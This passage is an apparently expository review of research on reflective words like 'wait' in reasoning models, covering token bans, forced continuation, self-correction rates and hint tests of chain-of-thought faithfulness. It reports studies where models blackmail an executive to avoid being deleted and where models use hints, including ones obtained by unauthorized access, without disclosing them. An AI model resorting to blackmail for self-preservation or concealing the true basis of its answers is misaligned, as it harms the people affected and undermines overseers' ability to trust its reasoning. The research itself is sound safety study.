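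Cheng and colleagues caution that pushing on a direction can control backtracking even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. They also looked at activations they hadn't altered. In all three models, a word like "wait" was more likely when the reading on the confidence direction was lower. Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, which had been through reinforcement learning, were also more likely to stop at the proposed answer when the reading was higher. The third model, which had learned from R1's transcripts, showed no link between the reading and stopping. Imitation may have taught it when to sound unsure but not when to stop, though one model isn't enough to establish that. Models can also stop for reasons other than confidence. Some responses ended with a remark such as "Given how much time I have spent", followed by an answer the model had not become sure of.

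## What happens when reflective words are removed or added

Researchers can also change a model's words instead of its activations. They can ban "wait" while the model writes, or insert it where the model was about to stop. If accuracy stays the same without the word, the model didn't need it on those questions. If accuracy rises with the word added, the word can prompt the model to do useful work.

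Neither result shows what a "wait" meant when the model wrote it without intervention. Suppose a chess player always taps the table before changing their mind about a move. If we tied the player's hands, they would play just as well, but their earlier taps would still have been excellent signs of a change of mind. If someone else tapped the table and the player looked at the board again, the tap would have caused the second look even though the player had no doubts.

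### Banning the words

The best-known ban on reflective words is NoWait, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested on several kinds of model in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran the model QwQ-32B 32 times on the 2025 AIME and listed 17 words it used often, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "verify", but also "now", "other" and "any".

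For each model, the researchers listed every token that contained one of these words and removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". While the model was writing, they set the scores of the tokens left on the list to a large negative number, which makes their probability practically zero. The other tokens then share the probability this frees up, so the model continues with a different word. In the earlier example with scores of 2 for "So", 1 for "Wait" and 0 for "The", banning "Wait" would raise "So" from 67% to 88% and "The" from 9% to 12%.

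These are the results for three models trained with reinforcement learning. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than the AIME.

| Model and test | Normal accuracy (%) | Accuracy with ban (%) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.25 | 95.50 | −30% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.33 | 71.33 | −16% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.67 | 68.00 | −31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, AMC 2023 | 90.00 | 96.00 | −28% |
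| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, AIME 2024 | 70.00 | 69.33 | −26% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, AIME 2025 | 59.33 | 62.67 | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC 2023 | 97.50 | 96.67 | −13% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.33 | 83.33 | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.67 | 64.44 | −14% |

Accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in four. Most of the changes are too small to mean much, since five runs of the 30 AIME problems give 150 answers, and two percentage points is only three of them. These models could evidently do competition maths about as well without the words, and with less text.

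The ban did more harm to other models. Two models that answer questions about images lost accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.11 to 7.25 points, which doesn't fit the abstract's statement that the method works "without compromising model utility". Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned by imitating a stronger one, lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues infer that imitation makes a model dependent on the words. That may be right, but size could also explain the difference, because the imitating models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the model they were compared with had 32 billion.

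### Reflection in other words

If a model still reflects when reflective words are banned, the ban doesn't test whether it needs reflection. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B worked through essentially the same algebra five times without the ban. Under the ban, it still rejected a false solution and checked the final numbers against both original equations, once each.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of suppressing their longer list of markers in two small models trained on R1's transcripts. They either banned the words outright or asked the model to avoid them and write formally. The request suppressed the words poorly, and in some cases the models wrote "wait" more often than before, but it could still reduce the reflection itself. On school maths problems, another model judged that many of the reflective responses from the larger of the two models no longer contained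 any reflection after the request, whereas nearly all still did after the ban. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.7% with the request and to 89.5% with the ban. We would expect this pattern if checking matters more than the words, although the request also changed the style of the whole response.

One response under the ban contained the sentence "There must be a mistake in my understanding." The model then reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350. A reader looking for "wait" or "hmm" would have missed this correction.

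Yu and colleagues also banned ordinary words, such as "total" and "value", for comparison. Both models did better on all four tests when the reflection markers were banned than when the ordinary words were. However, responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, so a ban that shortens responses could raise accuracy just by letting more of them finish.

Other bans have produced conflicting results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but" less likely shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens on a standard maths test and hardly affected accuracy. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) reports that banning "thinking tokens" clearly lowered accuracy, while banning other tokens made little difference. But that study chose its tokens by finding the points where the model's activations carried the most information about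 the correct answer, and banned the tokens the model tended to write there. Tokens chosen this way are more likely to affect accuracy than words chosen because they sound reflective.

### Making a model continue with "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested adding a reflective word. They trained a model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. When the model was about to end its chain of thought, they could block the ending and add "Wait" to make it continue. Doing this several times raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15 of 30 problems (50%) to 17 (57%).

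The result made adding "Wait" look like a simple way to raise accuracy by using more computation. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding the word could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the model repeated its earlier answer, and on some it switched back and forth between answers. The paper attributes most of the apparent link between length and accuracy to another part of the method, where researchers cut the reasoning short. A model does worse when it has to stop early, but that doesn't mean it would do better if it continued past its normal stopping point.

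Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeatedly added "Wait" to the output of three small models trained on R1's transcripts. Accuracy rose and then fell. On school maths problems, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. With added "Waits", its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens but fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens.

They explain both the rise and the fall by a wider spread of answers. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with spread $m$, and the reward for an answer is another bell curve, with spread $r$ and its centre at the best answer. If the two centres are a distance $d$ apart, the average reward is:

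$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\;e^{-d^2/(2V)}, \qquad V = m^2 + r^2$$

Suppose the centres are 3 apart and the reward's spread is 1. If the model's spread is also 1, almost all its answers miss and the average reward is about 0.03. As the model's spread grows, more answers land near the best one, and the average peaks at about 0.08 when the spread is 2.8. At a spread of 10, the answers are too scattered and the average falls to about 0.04. The model's centre hasn't moved, so the early improvement came only from the wider spread. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains in real models largely an illusion.

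They tested this by sampling many final answers after each "Wait" and measuring their entropy, which is 0 when all the answers are the same and rises as they vary more. On the school problems, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. This is good evidence that forcing a model to continue eventually makes its answers erratic, and it fits the later fall in accuracy.

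The explanation is less convincing for the early rise. Scattering wrong answers along a line brings some of them closer to the right one, but a model that answers 20 instead of 19 is still wrong. At 82% accuracy, the right answer was probably already the model's most likely answer on most questions, so random scatter should have lowered accuracy. The five-point rise suggests that some of the added text corrected mistakes. Those corrections would also have made the answers more varied for a while, so we can't use entropy to distinguish them from scatter.

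Ghosal and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and later results on a newer model of that size are no better. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), adding "Wait" to a version of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy slightly, from 29.17% to 28.47%, when the limit was 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 16,000, accuracy rose by 0.48 points, but the model used 11,275 extra tokens.

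An added "Wait" may help most when a model has stopped too early. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that two models reasoned more briefly about olympiad problems when the problems came with a long input. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the end of these shortened chains of thought. Both models became more accurate, and they gained more if the researchers removed the long input before letting them continue. The same sentence after the same reasoning therefore led to more useful checking when the long input was gone.

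### Testing one sentence at a time

A ban removes every "wait" from a chain of thought, whether or not it matters. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined which sentences matter, using a 14-billion-parameter model and ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the study used one chain of thought that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

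For each sentence $S$, they let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence there. They kept only the new sentences that differed clearly in meaning, then compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}(a)$ and $p_{\text{without}}(a)$ are the shares of continuations that end in answer $a$. The importance is 0 if the sentence makes no difference to the final answers, and it grows as the two sets of answers diverge. If the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 40% of those without it, and answers 20 in the rest, the importance is about 0.38.

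By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, were more important on average than calculations or recalled facts. In one problem, the model had to find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. It then wrote that it would recheck, and its next sentence began converting the number to decimal. That sentence sharply raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19. Much later, the model wrote that 20 was wrong because leading zeros don't count.

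Banning "wait" can leave accuracy unchanged even if backtracking sentences matter this much. A model that can't write "wait" can still backtrack in other words, whereas Bogdan and colleagues compared each sentence with replacements that had a different meaning. They also chose problems on which the model was unreliable and left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Their averages therefore apply to backtracking while the answer is still open. *Oops, Wait* gives "Wait, but actually" as a typical phrase before the probability of the answer jumps, and "Wait, but let me double-check" as a typical phrase afterward.

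Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, came to a more sceptical conclusion with a different measure. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, or deleted the step if it had none, and made the model answer at once. They recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two changes:

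$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right)$$

They call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point. In a version of the paper that covers newer models, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on a standard maths test were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model had calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the same figure to more decimal places. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

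A check that confirms an answer will change little, so a low score with the earlier steps intact is not strong evidence against it. Changing the earlier numbers is a better test, because a model that relies on a correct check should then use it to recover. In some cases, the models instead followed the wrong numbers and did not use a correct check. Steering the models to use such checks fixed at most about 51% of these cases.

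The two measures can disagree about the same sentence. "Let me convert it to decimal instead" barely changes what a model would answer at that moment, because the conversion hasn't happened yet. The sentence could therefore get a very low True-Thinking Score and still determine the final answer. When Bogdan and colleagues tried forced answering themselves, calculations came out as most important and the turning point in the binary problem no longer showed up.

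Steps can also score low because they repeat each other, so changing any one of them makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the lowest-scoring half of one model's steps together, which preserved most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. Many of the low-scoring steps were therefore dispensable, at least when the model had the rest of the reasoning to work from.

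*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes on a model's activations can predict which sentences repeated continuation will show to be important. This could greatly reduce the computation such tests need, but it requires access to the model's internal state.

### Sentences the model would not have written

An inserted sentence may have little effect because it doesn't fit the text around it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in two scenarios in *Thought Branches*. In one, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to delete it. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, a pause or a question into the models' reasoning to see whether these would discourage the blackmail. They wrote some of the sentences and took others from different chains of thought.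 For the rest, they let the model continue many times from the same point and picked continuations with the intended meaning.

The borrowed and handwritten sentences had effects close to zero on average. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and with some kinds of sentences, the blackmail disappeared. In one case, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went on discussing the executive's keycard as before. In another, the model itself wrote "However, that's speculative" about a plan to interfere with the deletion, and switched to writing to the board about the risks.

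The results were different for maths problems, where the model carried on as if nothing had happened after 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of its own sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. "Wait, let me check that" makes sense after almost any calculation, which may be why adding "Wait" can work.

Removing a sentence can mislead researchers too, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to regenerate the text before an idea stops reappearing, and call this its *resilience*. When they replaced each sentence once, all types of sentence in the blackmail scenario seemed about equally important. Planning sentences stood out only when they considered just the continuations in which the removed idea never returned. Their classification had no category for doubt, so we can't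 tell from this how resilient doubts are.

The model's own doubts had a large effect, but this doesn't show that it had really been doubting, because every continuation started from the same text and therefore from the same internal state. Whether the model then wrote a doubt or carried on with its plan depended on the random draw of tokens. The experiment shows that a doubt can change a decision once it is in the text, even if it got there by chance.

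## Whether announced reconsideration corrects mistakes

When a model reconsiders and changes its answer, it can correct a mistake or introduce one. To measure how often unprompted reconsideration helps, researchers can compare a model's answers before and after it, or compare transcripts with and without reconsideration. The first method gives clearer results because it compares each chain of thought with itself.

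### The first answer and the last

Models often write down a possible answer long before they stop reasoning. *First Try Matters* collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, listed every line in each chain that gave an answer to the question, and a program then checked whether each answer was right. The paper counted everything between one answer and the next as a reflection, whatever words it contained.

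Over 90% of the reflections merely confirmed the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

These rates make correction look rarer than it is, because most reflections started from a right answer and had nothing to correct. It is more useful to know how many wrong first answers the models repaired. The paper's accuracy figures, averaged over the five sets, allow an estimate:

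| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Wrong first answers repaired, net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 |

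The last column is the rise in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. It is a net figure because models also changed some right answers to wrong ones. On net, reflection after the first answer corrected between a fourteenth and a fifth of the mistakes. By the paper's token counts, this reflection made up between 15% and 41% of each model's reasoning.

The models repaired their mistakes more often on easy problems. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, they repaired between 29% and 67% of their wrong first answers. On the 2024 AIME, no model repaired more than 9%, and one became slightly less accurate. This makes sense if mistakes on easy problems are mostly slips, which a second look can catch, while those on hard problems come from not knowing how to solve them.

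Some of the apparent corrections on MATH-500 may be extraction errors, though. People who checked 426 of the extracted answers found about 6% faulty, for example because the line did not contain an answer to the question. Only 5% to 16% of first answers on MATH-500 were counted as wrong, so faulty extractions could account for a good part of those errors. If an intermediate result was mistaken for a first answer, a model that went on to give the right answer would seem to have corrected itself.

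The researchers also tried ending Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as a small detector spotted an answer. This used 30% fewer tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The researchers call the drop modest, but the number of wrong answers rose by about a quarter. Some of the loss probably came from the detector, which may sometimes have stopped the model before it had reached an answer. On the 2024 AIME, stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, even though the model's first answers had been only 0.4 points less accurate than its final ones.

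The study leaves out everything that happens before the first answer. If a model writes "wait, that's the wrong formula" halfway through a calculation and then reaches the right result, the study counts the correction as part of a successful first try. The finding that reconsideration seldom changes an answer therefore applies only to finished answers, and the study doesn't measure how often models correct themselves before reaching one.

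Six of the eight models also gave more answers per chain on MATH-500 than on either year's AIME, which is harder. Magistral averaged about nine answers per chain on MATH-500 and about four on the AIME. Repeated checking, at least after the model has an answer, is therefore a poor sign that a problem was hard for it.

### Learning from reflection without learning to correct

If reflection rarely corrects an answer, it is odd that training on reflective transcripts makes models more accurate. To find out why, the researchers took chains of thought that had stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each chain off after the first answer, the second and so on up to the sixth, and had the model that wrote it complete each version with a final answer. They then trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six sets of these transcripts, one for each cutoff. Every set had 28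 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection had only about half as many problems as the set with the least (3,405 against 6,754).

With transcripts from Qwen3-8B, training on six answers per chain raised accuracy by about 4 points compared with training on one. Nearly all of this gain (3.75 points) came from more accurate first answers, and better correction added only 0.3 points. With transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which correction contributed 1.15.

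The trained models didn't use more tokens to reach a first answer, so longer preparation doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that reflective transcripts show several ways of solving the same problem, and that models learn from this variety. That is plausible, since a check often works by redoing a problem with another method. But they didn't test this explanation, for example by also training models on transcripts that repeat the same method six times.

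Researchers tested whether models learn to correct mistakes from examples of correction. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one transcript in which Qwen3-8B fixed a wrong answer and another in which it only confirmed right ones. They trained models on five mixtures of these transcripts, ranging from none corrective to all corrective. The mixture made no consistent difference to accuracy. After a wrong answer, the trained models' next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, whichever mixture was used.

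Reinforcement learning seems to work similarly. The researchers compared two models before and after it. First answers became 4.6 and 7.7 points more accurate, while the gain from later reflection grew by at most 0.3 points. A model can therefore write more reflective text and become more accurate during training without getting much better at fixing its answers. This is another reason to be cautious about DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment", in which reflective words and accuracy rose together.

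### A million transcripts

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used the second method, comparing transcripts with and without a reconsideration. They looked for *reasoning shifts*, points where the text drops one strategy for another, and for a stricter kind of event that they call an "aha" moment.

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro define an "aha" moment for one problem and one saved version of a model in training. All earlier versions must have mostly failed at the problem, they must have rarely shifted strategy on it, and the current version must be right more often in attempts that contain a shift than in its attempts overall. Such moments were rare. Those of the smallest model at one setting occurred in 0.45% to 2.80% of the combinations of problem and version, depending on how strict the first two conditions were.

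This definition captures a sudden breakthrough during training, but it is too narrow to show whether "wait" fixes mistakes. A model that regularly corrected itself from the first day of training would have no "aha" moments. A model can also meet the definition by luck. Each version made eight attempts at a problem, and in several of the published examples, the only attempt that contained a shift was also the only correct one.

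The data on ordinary reasoning shifts are more useful. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, separately on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. For each task, they tested 20 saved versions of the model on 500 maths problems, 130 clues or 500 Rush Hour puzzles. Each version tried every item eight times at each of four *temperatures*, settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. This produced 723,200 transcripts, and tests of two larger models on maths added another 320,000.

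To find shifts, the researchers searched for phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "I realize". GPT-4o judged whether the text around each phrase really abandoned an earlier idea, and counted doubtful cases as no shift. On 20 test examples, it agreed with the majority of human judges 90% of the time. Pairs of human judges agreed with each other only 70% of the time, so shifts aren't easy for people to identify.

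GPT-4o found a shift in 6.31% of all transcripts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of the transcripts with a shift had the right answer, compared with 16.44% of those without. According to the abstract, shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" rather than a way for models to correct themselves.

### What the average hides

The contrast between 2.57% and 16.44% combines three very different tasks. The first three rows below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the rest are for other models on maths:

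| | Transcripts with a shift (%) | Right without a shift (%) | Right with a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Maths | 2.6 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 65.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0 | 54.3 | 20.4 |

About 45,800 (83%) of the small model's roughly 55,300 transcripts with a shift came from Rush Hour. The model almost never solved these puzzles with or without a shift, so they can't show whether shifting helps. But they lower the average accuracy of transcripts with a shift much more than that of the others. Without Rush Hour, 15% of transcripts with a shift are right, compared with 28% of those without. The gap in percentage points is about the same, but transcripts without a shift are about twice as likely to be right, rather than more than six times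 as likely.

Maths accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap, and all five models were less accurate there when their reasoning shifted. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is hard to interpret. The maths prompt told models to use at most 750 tokens, but the later version of R1 in *First Try Matters* used about 2,200 on average just to reach its first answer on the same problems, and it got 98.4% of them right in the end. With the 750-token prompt, R1 got only about half of them right, so it was probably not reasoning as it normally would. The paper also gives two different rates for R1's shifts on these problems, at most 0.25% in the text and about 5% in a table.

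The paper's crossword results conflict. In one table, accuracy was twice as high after a shift, but in another, covering the same 83,200 transcripts, it was 6 points lower. The difference also depended on temperature. At a temperature of 0, answers with a shift were right 37% of the time and the others 8%, while at the highest setting, answers with a shift did slightly worse. At 0 the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the eight attempts at a clue should be nearly identical. The fewer than 200 shifts at that setting may therefore come from only a few dozen separate cases.

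Some of the crossword shifts came from the prompt rather than the model. The prompt instructed the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, and included a worked example for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", which has a six-letter answer. The example starts with a search for a hidden word, rejects this as a wrong path, and then combines IN ("at home") with SOLE (a fish) to make INSOLE. The same clue was also in the test, and one of the published shifts repeats the prompt's solution almost word for word, so even the wrong path and the reconsideration were copied. If many of the crossword shifts came about like this, their accuracy is weak evidence that reconsidering corrects mistakes, since the copied text already leads to the right answer.

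### Harder problems and bad starts

The lower accuracy in maths doesn't mean that shifting made the answers worse. Models may change strategy more often on hard problems, which they also get wrong more often.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy problems and 1,000 at hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy attempts and 10% of the hard ones right, whether or not it shifts. It shifts in 10 easy attempts and 90 hard ones. Of the 100 attempts with a shift, 9 easy and 9 hard ones are right, or 18%. Of the 1,900 attempts without a shift, 982 are right, or 52%. Shifting seems to lower accuracy by 34 percentage points, although it had no effect on any answer.

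A statistical model that compares attempts at the same problem reduced the gap in maths from 18.4 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. So differences between problems accounted for more than half of the apparent harm.

Even the smaller gaps don't necessarily mean that reconsidering does harm, because attempts at the same problem can go differently from the start. In one attempt the model may choose a good method and have no reason to reconsider. In another it may make an early mistake, run into a contradiction and write "wait". The second attempt is more likely to fail, but it might have been even more likely to fail without the "wait".

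To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would have to compare continuations of the same unfinished text with and without one, much as Bogdan and colleagues did for single sentences. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes a partial version of this method. The researchers cut chains of thought at each "Wait", made the model answer 100 times from there, and recorded how the share of right answers changed from one "Wait" to the next. This avoids comparing good attempts with bad ones. But a rise between two "Waits" could come from the ordinary calculation in between. The researchers also examined these changes in successful chains, where the share should rise at some point whether or not the "Waits" helped.

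The evidence that shifts are a symptom of instability is also mixed. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the response. More uncertain responses were more likely to contain a shift in crosswords, as we would expect of a symptom, but less likely to in maths. Among the most uncertain fifth of the maths responses, the comparison within problems found no reliable difference in accuracy between responses with and without a shift.

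The cause matters less to someone who only wants to predict whether an answer is right. In these models, a visible change of strategy in a maths transcript was a sign that the answer might be wrong, and a cue phrase alone was a much weaker sign. In a check at the highest temperature, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 26% of the maths transcripts that contained a cue phrase and in 30% of the others.

### Asking for a second look

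d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested prompted reconsideration. After a model had answered, they queried it again with an added sentence, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. The second answer fixed 50,574 mistakes and spoiled 23,500 right answers. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points in crosswords and barely changed in Rush Hour.

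Random variation alone can't explain a net gain this large. If the second answers had been another draw from the same process, about as many would have got worse as better. But the experiment didn't include a second pass without the sentence, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the request to reconsider. The model may have benefited from more room to work, or from a second chance to put its answer in the required format. The sentence also contains "step by step", which is close to a well-known prompt for making models write out their reasoning. Good controls would be a second pass with a neutral sentence and another with "step by step" but no suggestion of an error.

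According to the abstract, prompting a model to reconsider when it is uncertain "reliably improves accuracy". In maths, the gain was larger for the most uncertain fifth of first attempts (15.4 points) than for the rest (5.8). We would expect some of that difference from any second attempt, because an unusually confused response is partly bad luck and the next one tends to be better. When the researchers took the problem and the first result into account, uncertainty no longer predicted success on the second attempt in the main maths data, although it did in a smaller follow-up experiment.

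The effect also differed between models. The second pass raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 5.97 points and lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.19 points.

Whether a second look helps probably depends on how often the model would be right without one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined this on HotpotQA, a question set where prompting models to reflect had lowered accuracy. The researchers first sampled several answers to each question to see how many were right. On questions people had rated medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of the sampled answers were wrong, and often hurt when half or more were right. On hard questions, it usually helped unless every sampled answer was already right.

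Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Changing an answer can't make things worse when all the answers to a question are wrong, or better when they are all right, so even a model that changed its answers at random would show some of the pattern. Users usually don't know which situation they are in. They can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

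### Checks that miss the mistake

A model can reconsider at length without checking the part of its work that is wrong. If it has misread an angle in a diagram, for example, going over the algebra again will confirm the wrong result. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) tested models on maths problems that include pictures. Choosing the most common of several answers worked better than having the model check its own answers and pick the best. "Aha moments" did not reliably improve results, and the models made poor use of the picture when checking.

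Reflection may also get worse as a chain of thought goes on. *FoE* (2026) reports that reflection was less frequent, less complete and shallower in later solutions than in the first, for models of nearly all sizes. When the researchers inserted prompts pointing out an error, models were more likely to find and fix it in the first solution. In later solutions, they more often refused to correct it or made what the paper calls a fake correction. This fits the finding that answers seldom change after the first try, and suggests that a lack of mistakes isn't the only reason.

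### Small models and current ones

Most of the models in these studies are small, and all of those named here are well behind the best models of late 2026. The million transcripts came from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that improved only a little with their extra training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, went from 31% to 35% in maths. A model this weak may detect that an approach has failed but be unable to find a better one. These results are therefore weak evidence about models that have several good methods to choose from.

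*First Try Matters* is better evidence on the effect of model size because it includes DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 685 billion parameters. R1 also changed few of its answers, and it repaired a smaller share of its mistakes than Qwen3-8B did (14% against 19%). So size alone didn't make the models better at correcting finished answers. However, R1 got 89% of its first answers right, so it had few mistakes to repair, and the problems it got wrong were probably harder on average.

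Reconsideration may lead to corrections more or less often in newer models. They may get even more answers right the first time, so that nearly all of their later checking is confirmation. They may also have become better at noticing errors, especially in long tasks where a mistake shows up before there is a final answer to check. A model that runs a program and sees it fail also gets new information, unlike a model rereading its own algebra. A "wait" after a failed test could therefore lead to a correction much more often than a "wait" after a finished calculation, but none of these studies measured that.

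## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A model can reach the right answer and still give reasons that played no part in reaching it. The most important marker here is "because", which has two uses. It introduces a cause in "the bridge is closed because the river flooded", and evidence in "the river must have flooded, because the bridge is closed". When a model writes "the answer is C because fish can contain toxins", it may be offering evidence for C, as a textbook would, or reporting what led it to choose C. The evidence can be sound even if the model chose C for some other reason. But people who read a chain of thought to learn how a model reached its answer take "because" as a report, which would then be false.

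### Giving the model a hint

To check a model's stated reasons, researchers need to know something that influenced its answer. In a hint test, they supply that influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the clue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the clue. If the clue changes 40 out of 100 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%, because only the changed answers count.

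In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 would mention a clue to the answer when they had used one. It compared this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits to using it. Some clues were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, while others presented the answer as the result of unauthorized access to a system. Averaged over all types of clue, Claude mentioned the clue in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the group of clues that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the clue were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

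Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems. The researchers expected that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also mention more of what influenced it. The rate of such mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

A further experiment rewarded models for giving answers that followed a wrong clue. The models learned to follow the clues in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the clues less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model gets a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, and a clue points to the wrong answer, fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the clue.

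### A larger test with higher rates

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models six types of clue, all pointing to wrong options. Five of the six types led the models to switch answers 10,276 times in total. For each switch, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the clue. Overall, 69.7% were judged to do so, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

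In Young's test, R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's test. The increase doesn't show that R1 had become more likely to disclose its reasons, because Young's clues were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company that hosted the model may have updated it.

The method of judging matters a great deal. Young also used a second method, which counted any typical phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to three other models:

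| Clue | Switched answers | Acknowledged, Claude as judge (%) | Acknowledged, second method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

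Claude was told to look for reasoning that depended on the clue, not just mentioned it, which probably explains the large gap for the professor clue. A model might write that the professor believes C, say it will work the problem out itself, and then argue for C on other grounds. The second method counts this as an acknowledgement, but a reader would still be misled about why the model chose C.

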